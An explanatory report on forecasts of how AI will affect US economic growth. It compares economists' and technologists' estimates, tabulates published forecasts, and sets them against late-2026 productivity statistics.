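Tamay Besiroglu also disputes that such an acceleration would break with history. In Asterisk's *The Great Inflection?*, he points to the accelerations that came with farming and industry, and to double-digit growth in countries that were catching up with richer ones. The catch-up examples apply less well to the United States, which has no more advanced economy to catch up with.

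Moll and Imas suggest that people at AI companies expect too much because they generalise from their own surroundings, where AI has changed everything. They add that some may have an interest in believing it, or be too taken with the mathematics of growth. Economists could make the opposite mistake and generalise from two centuries in which no machine could do a researcher's job. Asterisk's *Why can’t technologists and economists agree on AI?* (2026) suggests that the two groups may differ less in their views of AI than in what they believed before considering it.

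### What people forecast

Cunningham collected 14 forecasts published between 2023 and 2025. In twelve of them, AI adds less than 3 percentage points to yearly growth, and in about half of all 14 it adds less than 0.7 points. The other two, at 18 and 30 points, come from models in which AI eventually does all or nearly all work. The forecasts measure different things over different periods, so the exact numbers aren't comparable, but the gap between 3 and 18 points suggests that the main disagreement is over whether AI will replace people almost completely. Ege Erdil, who led the work on GATE, the model behind the highest forecast, said he doesn't personally expect growth to average 30 per cent in the United States over the next ten years.

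The next table adds more recent and informal forecasts. The budget office's figure comes from 赵, Gad Levanon's from EconoTimes, and Elon Musk's from 24/7 Wall St.'s *Elon Musk predicts AI will push US GDP growth to 4%* (2026). Moll and Imas quote Dario Amodei and Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher.

| Who | What they forecast | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| Congressional Budget Office | US GDP in the long run | 1.7% |
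| Levanon, a labour economist | US GDP to 2031 without a recession | 3–4% |
| Musk | US GDP in 2027 | about 4% |
| Moll and Imas | Baseline for the next 10 to 15 years | 4–5% |
| The median American adult | US GDP in 2030 | 5.3% |
| Amodei | GDP with powerful AI | 10–15% |
| Aschenbrenner | GDP in the coming decade | 30% or more |

The median adult's figure is indirect, because Korinek and colleagues surveyed 10,980 Americans in August 2026 about what AI will be able to do and how much people will use it, then fed the answers into their model. The middle half of the resulting growth rates ran from 3 to 10 per cent. About 30 per cent of respondents expected AI to save no time, even on work that suits it.

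McCrory's own estimate is closer to the economists' than to Amodei's. Based on how people use Claude, he calculates that today's models could add 1.8 percentage points to annual growth in output per hour if the gains spread through the economy over the next decade. That would roughly double the usual growth rate. The estimate assumes that AI stops improving.

Surveys that ask for a general impression also suggest gradual change. According to EconoTimes' *Clark Says AI Could Lift U.S. GDP to $44 Trillion by 2030* (2026), the Forecasting Research Institute found that about 80 per cent of each group it surveyed thought the world would change little by the end of 2030. Clark offered the $44 trillion figure not as a forecast but as American GDP in an extreme scenario, only under conditions resembling a singularity.

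### The latest productivity figures

American productivity is growing at a healthy but ordinary rate. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026), released on 8 December, reports that output per hour in business outside farming rose at an annual rate of 4.9 per cent in the third quarter of 2026, the fastest since 2020. A single quarter means little, however. Newsroom America's *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026* (2026) reported a first estimate of 3.6 per cent for that quarter.

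Longer periods are more informative:

| Period | Growth of output per hour, per year |
|---|---|
| Since 1947 | 2.2% |
| Late 2007 to late 2019 | 1.5% |
| Since late 2019 | 2.3% |
| Third quarter of 2025 to third quarter of 2026 | 2.4% |

Productivity growth has recovered from a weak decade to its long-run average. AI may have contributed, but the recent period begins three years before ChatGPT, and output per hour also rises when firms buy more machines. In manufacturing, productivity fell by 0.1 per cent over the past year. Workers' share of business output was 52.7 per cent, the lowest since records began in 1947. Automation would lower this share, but it had been falling for decades before AI could have affected it.

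None of this counts strongly against a later acceleration. In Korinek and colleagues' model, the three scenarios start from the same point in mid-2026 and barely differ before the end of 2027. Until then, the share of working time people spend using AI and how much of that work the AI does unaided would be better early signs than GDP.
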